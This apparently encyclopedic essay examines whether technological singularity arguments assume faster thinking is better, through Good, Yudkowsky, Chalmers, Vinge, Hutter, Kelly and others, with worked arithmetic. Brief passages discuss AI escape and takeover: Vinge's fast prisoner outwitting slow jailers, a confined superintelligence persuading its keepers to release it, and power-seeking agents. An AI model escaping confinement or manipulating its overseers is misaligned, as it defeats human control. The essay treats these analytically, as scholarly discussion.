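# Do Technological Singularity Arguments Assume That Faster Thinking Is Always Better?

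## What singularity arguments claim about speed, intelligence and value

The technological singularity is a predicted turning point at which machines become able to design machines more intelligent than themselves, so that machine intelligence rises rapidly past the human level. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article and spread it further with his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a popular audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Some writers use the word for any technological change too quick to predict, and others use it for a strict mathematical infinity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, places the core sense between these, as an intelligence explosion in which machine intelligence rises rapidly because each generation of machines designs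 a more intelligent one.

Critics complain that this whole line of thought assumes faster and greater thinking to be always better, and that it leaves out patience, contemplation and the slow testing of ideas against the world. The complaint runs together four claims that a person could accept or reject separately:

- the speed claim: machines will think much faster than people;
- the capability claim: a mind that thinks faster can do more;
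- the progress claim: more capable minds produce proportionately faster research, including research on better minds;
- the value claim: faster or more capable minds make things better.

Whether the complaint is fair depends on which of these the arguments use.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers adds that if people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it is itself one of the machines that people can design, so it can design something better than itself. The same holds for each successor. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would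 follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He says the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's definition does not depend on speed. It covers all intellectual activities, including patient ones such as checking a proof or giving up a favourite theory when the evidence goes against it. A machine that thought quickly but carelessly would not meet the definition. Good also distinguished quickness from ability. He credited the machines of his day with greater speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and people with greater imagination.

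Good came closer to the mistake that critics describe in an aside about cost. He thought a machine of merely human intelligence would be uneconomical, but that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He offered little support for this guess that more machinery produces better thought. The explosion argument depends instead on the assumption that each better designer can find the next improvement, which his definition of an ultraintelligent machine cannot guarantee.

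### The speed explosion

A separate argument predicts a speed explosion, a rapid rise in machine thinking speed as faster machines design still faster ones. Chalmers traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, although the model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is really about numbers and cost. Its main quantity, c, is the size of the computer science community, with today's human community as 1 and with machines of human ability counted as members. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

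dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

In words, money adds researchers, and it adds them faster as computing gets cheaper; and computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set the constant A so that a community of the present size doubles x every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because c grows at a rate proportional to its own square, it reaches infinity at a finite date, and changes in spending shift that date less than proportionally. If R is 1, enough to match the whole human community after a year at constant prices, c reaches infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of the money, it takes about twenty-one and a half years. Solomonoff did not believe c would become infinite and took the result as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He instead estimated that moderate spending would produce a community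 a hundred times larger after about eleven years.

No machine in this model needs to think faster than a person. An argument that does depend on thinking speed appears in "Staring at the Singularity", a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, which Chalmers quotes. The argument requires a distinction between outside time, which clocks measure, and subjective time, which is measured by how much thinking a mind has done. A mind's speed-up factor is the ratio of subjective to outside time, and for an ordinary human it is 1.

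Yudkowsky started from the observation that computing speed doubled about every two years. The engineers responsible were human, so two outside years were also two subjective years. He then supposed that a doubling always costs two subjective years, whoever does the work. Machine researchers who begin at human speed take two outside years over their first doubling. They now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two subjective years in one outside year, the next two in six months, and so on:

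2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − ½) = 4 years.

After ten doublings, the machines run at 1,024 times human speed, and about thirty-four hours remain before the four-year limit. In principle, infinitely many doublings fit within the four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level in the same period. He grants that the infinity is physically impossible, but doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

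The series is relevant to the complaint about patience because the machines do not rush by their own clocks. Each generation of designers spends two years of its own time on the next doubling, as human engineers did, and only the outside time shrinks. The sum leaves out any step that takes outside time no matter how fast the designers think, such as building a factory.

People objected to the series almost at once. On an internet mailing list in November 1996, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that progress could outpace the growing difficulty without enhanced smartness: "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered that computer power does not equal smartness, and that the claimed doubling every two subjective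 years needed a more detailed argument.

Another member of the list, William Kitchen, thought Hanson was wrong on the first point and right on the second. Kitchen wrote that if the machines already match human intelligence, extra speed alone could be enough. But engineers in 1996 already had design software that made them faster, and there were many more engineers than a few decades before. Yet the doubling time had stayed roughly level, so each doubling had taken more thought than the last, which undermines a series that assumes the amount stays fixed. Kitchen expected dramatic improvement at a roughly steady pace.

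Yudkowsky marked the essay obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky endorses neither its 2021 date for the singularity nor its reasoning from hardware trends in his later work. In a later paper, Yudkowsky framed the explosion as growth from "cognitive reinvestment", asking what a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers wanted an argument with numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one was false. He writes AI for artificial intelligence of at least human level and AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

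1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. War or a decision not to go ahead could be a defeater, but Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation.

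The third premise produces the explosion, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the gains compound, and intelligence increases a hundredfold within forty-nine generations. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a gain of 10 per cent yields only 5 per cent at the next generation and 2.5 per cent at the one after. In that case the improvements continue endlessly, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

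Chalmers's case for the proportionality thesis is brief. Small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing gave us the computer, for example, while the average human designs nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but a comparison between two humans is little evidence of the returns at a thousand times human ability. Chalmers recognizes that much depends on the thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to twenty-six commentaries, he regrets that none of them concentrated on it. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers and set off a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because proportionality fails for teaching.

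Speed plays a small, explicit role in these arguments. Chalmers assumes that intelligence and speed are conceptually independent, so an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence. A machine that only ran faster would be no closer to AI++ by his definitions. Fast hardware supports only the "soon after" part of his argument, because faster designers finish each generation sooner.

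In his reply to commentators, Chalmers agrees with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He is ready to place that being many levels above us, although only its speed and numbers need be superhuman. He suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and then stipulating which count as intelligence.

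### Which argument needs which claim

| Argument | Speed claim | Capability claim | Progress claim | Value claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | no | no | yes, for designing machines | no |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | no | no | yes, for cheaper computing | no |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | yes | yes, for designing computers | yes, at two subjective years per doubling | no |
| Chalmers, 2010 | only for the timing | no | yes, as the proportionality thesis | no |

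All four arguments depend on some version of the progress claim, which is the part most open to criticism. Only Yudkowsky's abandoned series requires fast thinking itself. The last column is empty because the arguments are predictions, which can come true whether or not the outcome is good. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the whole idea, but his formulation of it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* also makes no claim about value. In that formulation, a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and this growth will break the continuity of human history.

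These writers also considered whether an intelligence explosion would be good, and few simply welcomed it. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Solomonoff worried about its pace. He asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, the car, space travel, the hydrogen bomb and the computer all arriving within one year. He observed that people had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it, and he was not certain that they would use the predictions of very intelligent machines wisely either. Chalmers declines to settle whether an explosion would be good or bad. An end to disease would be good, but he thinks that merely living through an explosion could be bad for people, because of constant competition or because some intellectual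 work would come to seem pointless.

### Why many who expect an explosion fear it

The philosophical basis for this fear is the orthogonality thesis, which comes close to denying the value claim. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes it as the view that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The stock example is a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips, and which skillfully converts the solar system into them.

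Whether greater intelligence would bring better values depends largely on what "intelligence" means. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, takes it to mean skill in working out means to ends, which does not guarantee wisdom or benevolence. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's view that reason does not supply morality. Chalmers, who leans towards Hume, contrasts him with Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, then an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it.

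*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic on biological grounds. It argues that evolved intelligence is never free of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of organisms, but it is less reassuring about machines than it seems. The needs that shape a machine's intelligence might not be human needs, and Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which of them evolution tends to produce.

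Orthogonality removes a reason for expecting safety, but it does not by itself predict disaster. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out a further step. If agents with most possible final goals would find power useful, then nobody should be extremely confident, before releasing a very capable agent, that it will not seek power. On this view, greater ability makes an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous, because the agent is more likely to achieve that goal. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, concluded that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy what we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. This view is common among people who expect an explosion.

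### Who holds that faster is better

Some people, including Good, do make the value claim. His 1965 paper opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The word "early" makes this partly a claim about pace. According to the film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good believed that dangers such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race called for better thinking than people could manage unaided. The argument that follows the opening sentence doesn't depend on it. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover.

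Kurzweil is the best-known optimist, and Chalmers refers readers to his 2005 book for the ways in which a singularity might be good. Chalmers's own list of possible benefits includes cures for all known diseases, an end to poverty and extraordinary scientific advances. To argue for haste, accelerationists, who want AI developed as quickly as possible, must add the harm of delay, since people are dying now whom a more capable mind might save. Chalmers mentions this reason, but he attributes it to a confined superintelligence trying to persuade its keepers to release it. It is a real reason whoever offers it, but it assumes that the machine would be benevolent, which the orthogonality thesis puts in doubt.

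Sandberg (2018) gives a more sober account of the benefits of speed, listing productivity, timeliness, earlier results and changes in how feedback loops work. He counts loss of control over changes too fast to follow as a drawback, and adds that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones, since people or machines may make them on little data.

All of these reasons give speed instrumental value (value as a means to something else) rather than final value (value for its own sake), so each leaves room for cases in which slower is better. Someone could accept that delay is as harmful as claimed and still prefer to wait a year if waiting improved the chances of a good outcome enough. Chalmers reports one view that is closer to what critics have in mind, though he doesn't adopt it. On this view, if the objective value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, there is a case that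 replacing all humans with machines would be objectively good.

### The two forms of the charge

When critics say that singularity proponents overrate faster thinking, they may mean that proponents mistake speed for ability. Hanson made this point briefly in 1996, and a post about computer chess on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes it at greater length. According to the post, computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially over more than thirty years, yet the programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line.

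Chess supports the modest claim that more computing brings better play, but whether the improvement was proportionate depends on the measure. A player with a lead of 100 rating points can expect to win 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. When a player's rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Chalmers had warned that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

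The objection may instead be that singularity arguments confuse ability with value. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues against the idea that wisdom is only intelligence with more computing power and better data. On this account, intelligence is the ability to optimise for a given goal, while wisdom is the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. The paper cites the orthogonality thesis in support, since the thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. Critics who make this objection therefore agree on this point with people who expect an intelligence explosion and fear it. The objection applies only to those who infer that a more capable mind will be a better one.

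Patience and contemplation can fall under either heading. If they help a mind find things out, they are part of ability. Commentators similarly objected that Chalmers had left out understanding, embodiment and culture, and he replied that his argument allows machines to have these too. But he had also allowed that a measure of intelligence might correlate closely with the capacity to calculate and less closely with wisdom. If wisdom does not rise with the ability to design machines, an explosion in that ability could produce machines that are much better at design but no wiser.

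## A dog's mind run at high speed

Vinge (1993), who made the singularity famous, gave an early warning against mistaking speed for intelligence while discussing whether superhuman machines could be confined. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his essay, asks the reader to imagine being locked at home with little access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that over a period of years, by the prisoner's own clock, the prisoner would find a way to escape. A year for the prisoner is about thirty-two seconds for the masters, so an escape plan that took the prisoner ten years to perfect would take about five minutes of the masters' time.

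Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks as a person does, only faster. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million times normal speed would be tens of thousands of years of thought. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking. He could not say precisely what it would be like, but he imagined a dog that could think enormously fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

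Vinge clearly expects readers to answer no. He adds that many speculations about superintelligence seem to rest on the weak model, and that thinking about the strong one would produce better guesses about the future. So a leading proponent made the critics' point about his own side in 1993. When he returns to strong superhumanity later in the essay, he describes minds with abilities that a faster clock would not provide. They communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem.

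In the same essay, Vinge uses speed to explain why superhuman minds would bring rapid progress. He says that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He adds that machines that ran such simulations faster still would take us as far from our past as we are from the lower animals. This makes the difference between people and animals sound like one of speed, which the dog example contradicts. The two passages are compatible if people solve problems faster because they gained a new ability, testing a plan in imagination before acting on it, which a dog would still lack if its brain ran faster.

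### Walsh's objection and Yampolskiy's reply

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that speed alone does not bring intelligence, and that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He is answering proponents of the singularity, who, he says, point out that silicon is much faster than the brain and that its advantage doubles every two years or so. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that a faster processor could replace them.

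Vinge had used the sped-up dog to distinguish two kinds of superhuman mind, and he thought both were possible. Walsh uses it to argue against runaway growth in intelligence. It works less well for that purpose, because most versions of the singularity argument do not rely on faster thinking alone. Walsh's case also rests on other objections. One of the strongest, in his view, is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. He also expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years, and granted that faster computers would help people build it.

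His point about experience is weaker for some skills than for others. A chess program can play against itself as fast as its hardware allows, so faster hardware also lets it gain experience faster. A machine that is learning to look after children would still have to wait for the children to respond to what it does.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has done the experiment. He says that trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and that teachers with better methods and more time have taught very complex behaviour to people whom others had given up on. He argues that a dog might learn to play decent chess given thousands of years of training, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. To the objection that a dog lacks the brain structures needed for language and similar abilities, and so would need millions of years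 of evolution rather than training, he responds that some people are missing most of their brain but think almost normally, and that some patients' brains have compensated for serious damage. He compares the dog to the Intel 286, an early processor that was too slow for live speech recognition but could manage it if someone sped it up. He concludes that Walsh's argument is speculation until someone can test an accurately simulated dog.

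Yampolskiy is right that no one has run the experiment, but his comparisons all include outside help. A faster 286 can recognise speech only if a programmer has written the software. A dog's chess trainer already understands chess, but Vinge's dog has no teacher, and neither would a machine that went beyond human knowledge. The patients had human brains and grew up among people. Their cases suggest that a human mind can manage with less brain tissue, but they are poor evidence that extra time could make a dog's mind human.

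Yampolskiy also observes that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster mind would score higher. That is true of a person who could eventually answer every question, but speed doesn't help someone who couldn't see the pattern even with a week to look. In earlier work, which he quotes, Yampolskiy had argued that extra hardware improves a system's performance but not its ability to improve itself, which requires new algorithms. He and Walsh largely agree on this point.

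*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions two replies that do not depend on training the dog. A machine might have more powerful mental representations than people have, and so surpass them in the quality of its thought. Or engineers might emulate a human brain by running a detailed copy of it on a computer. On both replies, speed would not help a dog, but the machines in question would not be like dogs. The first machine would be strongly superhuman, while the second would be weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense but would start at the human level.

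### A programmer locked in a room

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 essay in *The New Yorker*, that even starting at the human level may not be enough. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, an online reply, quotes a passage in which Chiang imagines an AI program as capable as the average human programmer. Its owners make the computer a hundred times faster and let the program run for a year. Chiang compares this to "locking an average human being in a room for a hundred years" with a single programming task.

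Vinge's prisoner and Chiang's programmer are in nearly the same position, but the prisoner is a menace and the programmer seems unlikely to achieve much, because their tasks differ. To escape, the prisoner has to find one mistake by the jailers, which an ordinary person with enough patience could probably do. Designing a mind better than one's own may take ideas that an average programmer would not have in a century, especially alone. Chiang's example therefore depends heavily on the programmer being average and confined to a room. Over a hundred years, many able people who could read each other's results and build what they designed took computing from mechanical calculators to language models.

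The reply objects that Chiang treats the machine too much like a person. A person's intelligence is fairly stable through life, and nobody can attach a second brain to the first, whereas engineers can give an AI model as much computing power as they can afford. On this view, computing power is our main "intelligence knob", and we can turn it without understanding the resulting network. The history of the field supports this, and Walsh himself attributes the advances of deep learning largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, which need more processing power.

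But the reply describes a different experiment from Chiang's, because he kept the program the same and ran it faster. Engineers who use faster hardware to train a larger network produce a different program, and if it thinks better, they have gone beyond Vinge's weak superhumanity. So Chiang may well be right about his programmer, but he hasn't shown that a hundredfold gain in hardware is worth little, since its owners could use the gain for something other than speed.

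### Whether a fast mind could build a better one

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a way for the fast mind itself to cross from one kind to the other. As *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises it, he distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence:

- a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster;
- a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts;
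- a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, as people can do things that other animals cannot.

The guide compares minds to bakers, one of whom can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A single fast mind has some advantages over a crowd, because it doesn't have to divide up a task or spend time sharing findings among its parts. A crowd may have more varied knowledge, although a fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

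Bostrom says that these kinds differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do as it stands. But he thinks each could eventually produce the others, so they have the same indirect reach, which includes whatever their creations can do. A fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to research and build a better one. If he is right, the distinction between weak and strong superhumanity matters less than Vinge thought, because the weak kind would lead to the strong.

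The argument works only for some fast minds. Suppose that a mind makes k units of progress towards a better design in each year of its own time. With a speed-up factor of s, over T years of outside time, it makes

progress = k × s × T.

If human researchers would need a thousand years to design a better mind, the same researchers running a thousand times faster would need one year. A dog makes no progress on this problem at normal speed, so it would make none at any speed. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to a mind that can already do research, but not to Vinge's dog.

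Even for researchers, k might not stay constant. It would fall if the easy discoveries ran out or if the mind went stale. Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, seem more like a repeating tape loop than a person. A mind a million times faster than ours would reach that point in a day or two. To avoid this, it would have to use its speed to improve in some other way before then.

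There is a more principled reason for putting people and dogs on different sides of the line. *Genius dogs*, a post to an internet mailing list, starts from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any program it is given. A person of normal intelligence can do the same with enough scrap paper, time and patience. If everything a finite superintelligence does is computable, a fast enough person could do it too, by working through the right program by hand. The post asks whether a dog's brain could also be a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. A dog cannot follow written instructions, so it could not work through the program at any speed.

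The test shows that a fast person could run a better mind, but not that they could discover one, which Bostrom's argument requires. A clerk who carried out a superintelligence's program by hand would not need to understand it, and somebody would first have to find the program.

Walsh argues that those who treat human intelligence as a tipping point assume their conclusion, because nobody knows whether we are intelligent enough to start an intelligence explosion. That is fair as a complaint about certainty. But if people built a machine that could do research as well as they do, they would have shown some skill at designing minds, and the machine would presumably have that skill too. Whether the skill would be enough for the next step is an open question, and it concerns the progress claim rather than speed.

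### More thinking, fewer observations

So far, only the mind's own speed has changed. Marcus Hutter asks what happens to the world around it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an agent, meaning anything that perceives and acts, together with its environment, and speeds up one or both of them. Take an agent that performs 100 steps of thought per second and receives ten observations per second. Multiplying either speed by ten gives these results:

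| What runs ten times faster | Steps of thought per second | Observations per second | Steps per observation | Effect, according to Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 10 | starting point |
| The agent | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | better reasoned, less informed |
| The environment | 100 | 100 | 1 | better informed, less reasoned |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | no change from inside |

A faster agent has longer to think about everything that happens to it, and Hutter describes it as "more reflective and cognitive". This complicates the complaint that singularity arguments leave out contemplation, because a fast mind contemplates more than we do relative to the pace of the world around it. But it receives only a tenth as many observations for each step of thought, so it is short of things to contemplate. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, but suspects that there is a limit to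 how much any agent can do with limited information.

If a simulated world and its inhabitants sped up together, the inhabitants could not detect the change from within. If they had a window onto the outside, they would see the people there slow down but seem no less intelligent. Vinge's phrase "a thousand years of doggy living" suggests this case, with balls and rabbits speeding up along with the dog. The dog would have a very long but otherwise ordinary life. If only its brain sped up, it would have far more time to think about each ball, but its view of the ball would be no richer.

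Whether extra thinking helps also depends on how the mind uses it. Hutter points to anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. In simple, well-defined settings, such as some search and planning problems, a few of these algorithms would find the best possible answer if they had unlimited computing. On more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning, they stop improving before they reach the best answer. The argument about the dog is in effect about where its thinking would stop improving. Walsh thinks it would probably stop before the dog could play chess. Yampolskiy thinks it might not, and nobody has been able to test this.

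Some tasks also limit how intelligently any mind can perform them. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has a strategy that never loses, and nobody can play more intelligently than that. Hutter says that if the game were the whole world, its inhabitants could have a speed explosion but never an intelligence explosion. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but no practical computer can carry it out, so players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

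Even then, as with chess ratings, whether there is an explosion depends on how intelligence is measured. Hutter gives perfect chess an intelligence of 1 and imagines programs whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards it. On this scale, going from 0.9 to 0.99 is a small gain. If we use 1/(1 − I) instead, the same programs go from 10 to 100, and the score goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter thinks the first scale describes chess better, and that the infinity is probably not a real explosion.

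The world is much richer than chess, and Hutter does not know whether general intelligence has a limit that matters. His formal measure of intelligence has a maximum, but no real computer could reach it. He doubts that people are close to the limit but cannot rule it out. If we were close, more advanced minds would differ from us mainly in speed and in how much information they had, so we could record what they did and follow it in slow motion. This suggests a practical way to tell weak superhumanity from strong. Slowing down the recording would help us understand only the weak kind, just as a dog understands a chess game no better at a tenth of the speed.

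Hutter also observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster. Extrapolating from this, he thinks it plausible that minds much more intelligent than ours could exist. This supports the possibility of strong superhumanity but does not explain how to achieve it.

### Whether minds fall on one scale

The dog example assumes that a dog's mind ranks below a person's. The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that minds can be ranked this way. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he points out that nobody can rank animals such as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel, he says, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. He sees intelligence as many kinds of thinking in different combinations, with trade-offs between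 them, so no mind can be best at everything. On this view, the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and new machines will mostly be different from us rather than above us.

Kelly's list of possible minds includes one like a human mind that answers faster, which he calls the easiest AI mind to imagine. That ease may explain why so many speculations rested on Vinge's weak model. The list also includes a slow mind with a vast memory, which he calls dim but extremely wide, and an ultraslow mind that fast minds would not notice. He concedes that he could be wrong and that researchers might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

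In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) make the objection more precise. An explosion is a curve on a graph of intelligence against time. If intelligences can't be ranked, whatever rises on that graph is not intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a mind can be more or less general, depending on how wide a range of goals it can achieve and in how wide a range of environments. But there are very many goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them. One set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible might give a very different score.

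They call AI "strange intelligence" because it is likely to combine superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few people would make. So neither a single foolish error nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general ability. IQ scores may correlate with other abilities in people, but the test was designed for humans. This also weakens Yampolskiy's point that a faster mind would score higher on timed tests.

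Hutter tries to solve the problem of weights with a measure that averages an agent's performance over all the environments it might face, counting simpler environments more heavily. The result is a single number between zero and one. Hutter considers the measure objective and universal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would presumably answer that the preference for simplicity is one more choice of weights. Hutter's formula is precise, but other formulas may also be reasonable.

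Defenders of the singularity argument do not need a precise scale of intelligence. As Hutter summarises Chalmers's reply, there is something like intelligence, many mental capacities correlate with it, and if those capacities explode, intelligence may too. A rough notion of general ability is enough for this argument and for the dog example, since a dog cannot design a computer under any reasonable weighting of abilities. Comparing two minds is harder when each is better at something. Good's definition avoids this difficulty because it covers every intellectual activity.

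The feedback itself requires even less, because if machines get better at designing machines, the process can continue whether or not they also get better at remembering acorns. Kelly and the two philosophers have not ruled that out. Their objection counts against the further prediction that the resulting machines would surpass people at nearly everything. That would require a machine's other abilities to improve along with its ability to design, and the evidence that abilities rise together comes mainly from people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the pattern in machines to be different, and think people will probably remain better at some things for as long as their minds and machines work differently.

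## Scientific discovery that has to wait for experiments

A machine that could do research as well as people, and much faster, would still have to test its ideas. For many questions, that means running an experiment and waiting for the result. Kevin Kelly raised this objection in a 2008 post on The Technium called *Thinkism*, his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's ninety-seventh birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day. He contrasts this with a scenario that some believers in the singularity had described, in which the machine works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later has the parts for a device that can build more advanced devices.

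Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Kelly expects that people will one day run fast computer simulations of cells, but they would still have to test the simulations against real cells, and those tests could go no faster than the cells do.

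He argues only against instant discovery, and he hopes a superhuman AI would speed up science significantly and ask questions that no human would ask. He ends by telling readers they can relax, but that doesn't follow, because even a tenfold rise in the rate of discovery would be an upheaval. Of the four claims, he attacks the progress claim as it applies to research on physical things. Research on AI itself takes place mostly on computers and has its own delays.

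### How much a partial speed-up gains

Kelly's point has a simple arithmetical form, known in computing as Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on work a faster mind can accelerate, and let s be the factor by which it accelerates that work. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes ten years, four spent thinking and six waiting for experiments, so that p is 0.4. If the researchers think a hundred times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks, but the project still takes just over six years, which makes it only 1.66 times faster overall. Thinking a million times faster would save only about two more weeks, and no value of s can raise the overall speed-up above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The experiments are a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

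These numbers are only illustrative, and p surely varies greatly between fields. The calculation also assumes that a faster mind would run the same experiments in the same order as a slower one, an assumption Kelly's opponents reject.

### Better experiments, and fewer of them

*Think Twice* (2013), an online reply to Kelly, asks how much evidence a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments could go faster than people are used to. On the first question, it suggests that cleverer people might have made some inventions and discoveries much sooner with what they already had. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used one to discover cells until centuries after they became widespread.

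Another of its examples is less convincing. In one study, half of the respondents recognised Napoleon from a portrait of six by seven pixels, which contains about 168 bits. But they needed little new evidence because they had been looking at faces all their lives and had presumably seen Napoleon's before.

*Think Twice* suggests running experiments faster, making them smaller, running more at once and choosing them better. One robotic system for testing chemicals carries out 1,536 experiments at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. A physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from a tower. A more intelligent scientist might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one learns from a thousand.

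Simulation could also replace some experiments. Once tests have confirmed part of a model, researchers can rely on that part, as engineers rely on known physics when they design a bridge by calculation. This partly answers Kelly, because although each test of a simulation takes real time, researchers don't have to repeat it every time they use the result.

These replies change p, and not just s. When thought or simulation takes over from an experiment, the time that the experiment would have taken joins the share that a faster mind can accelerate. In the ten-year project, with s fixed at 100, the effect is large:

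| Years still spent waiting | p | Overall speed-up | Limit as s grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.17 | 10 |

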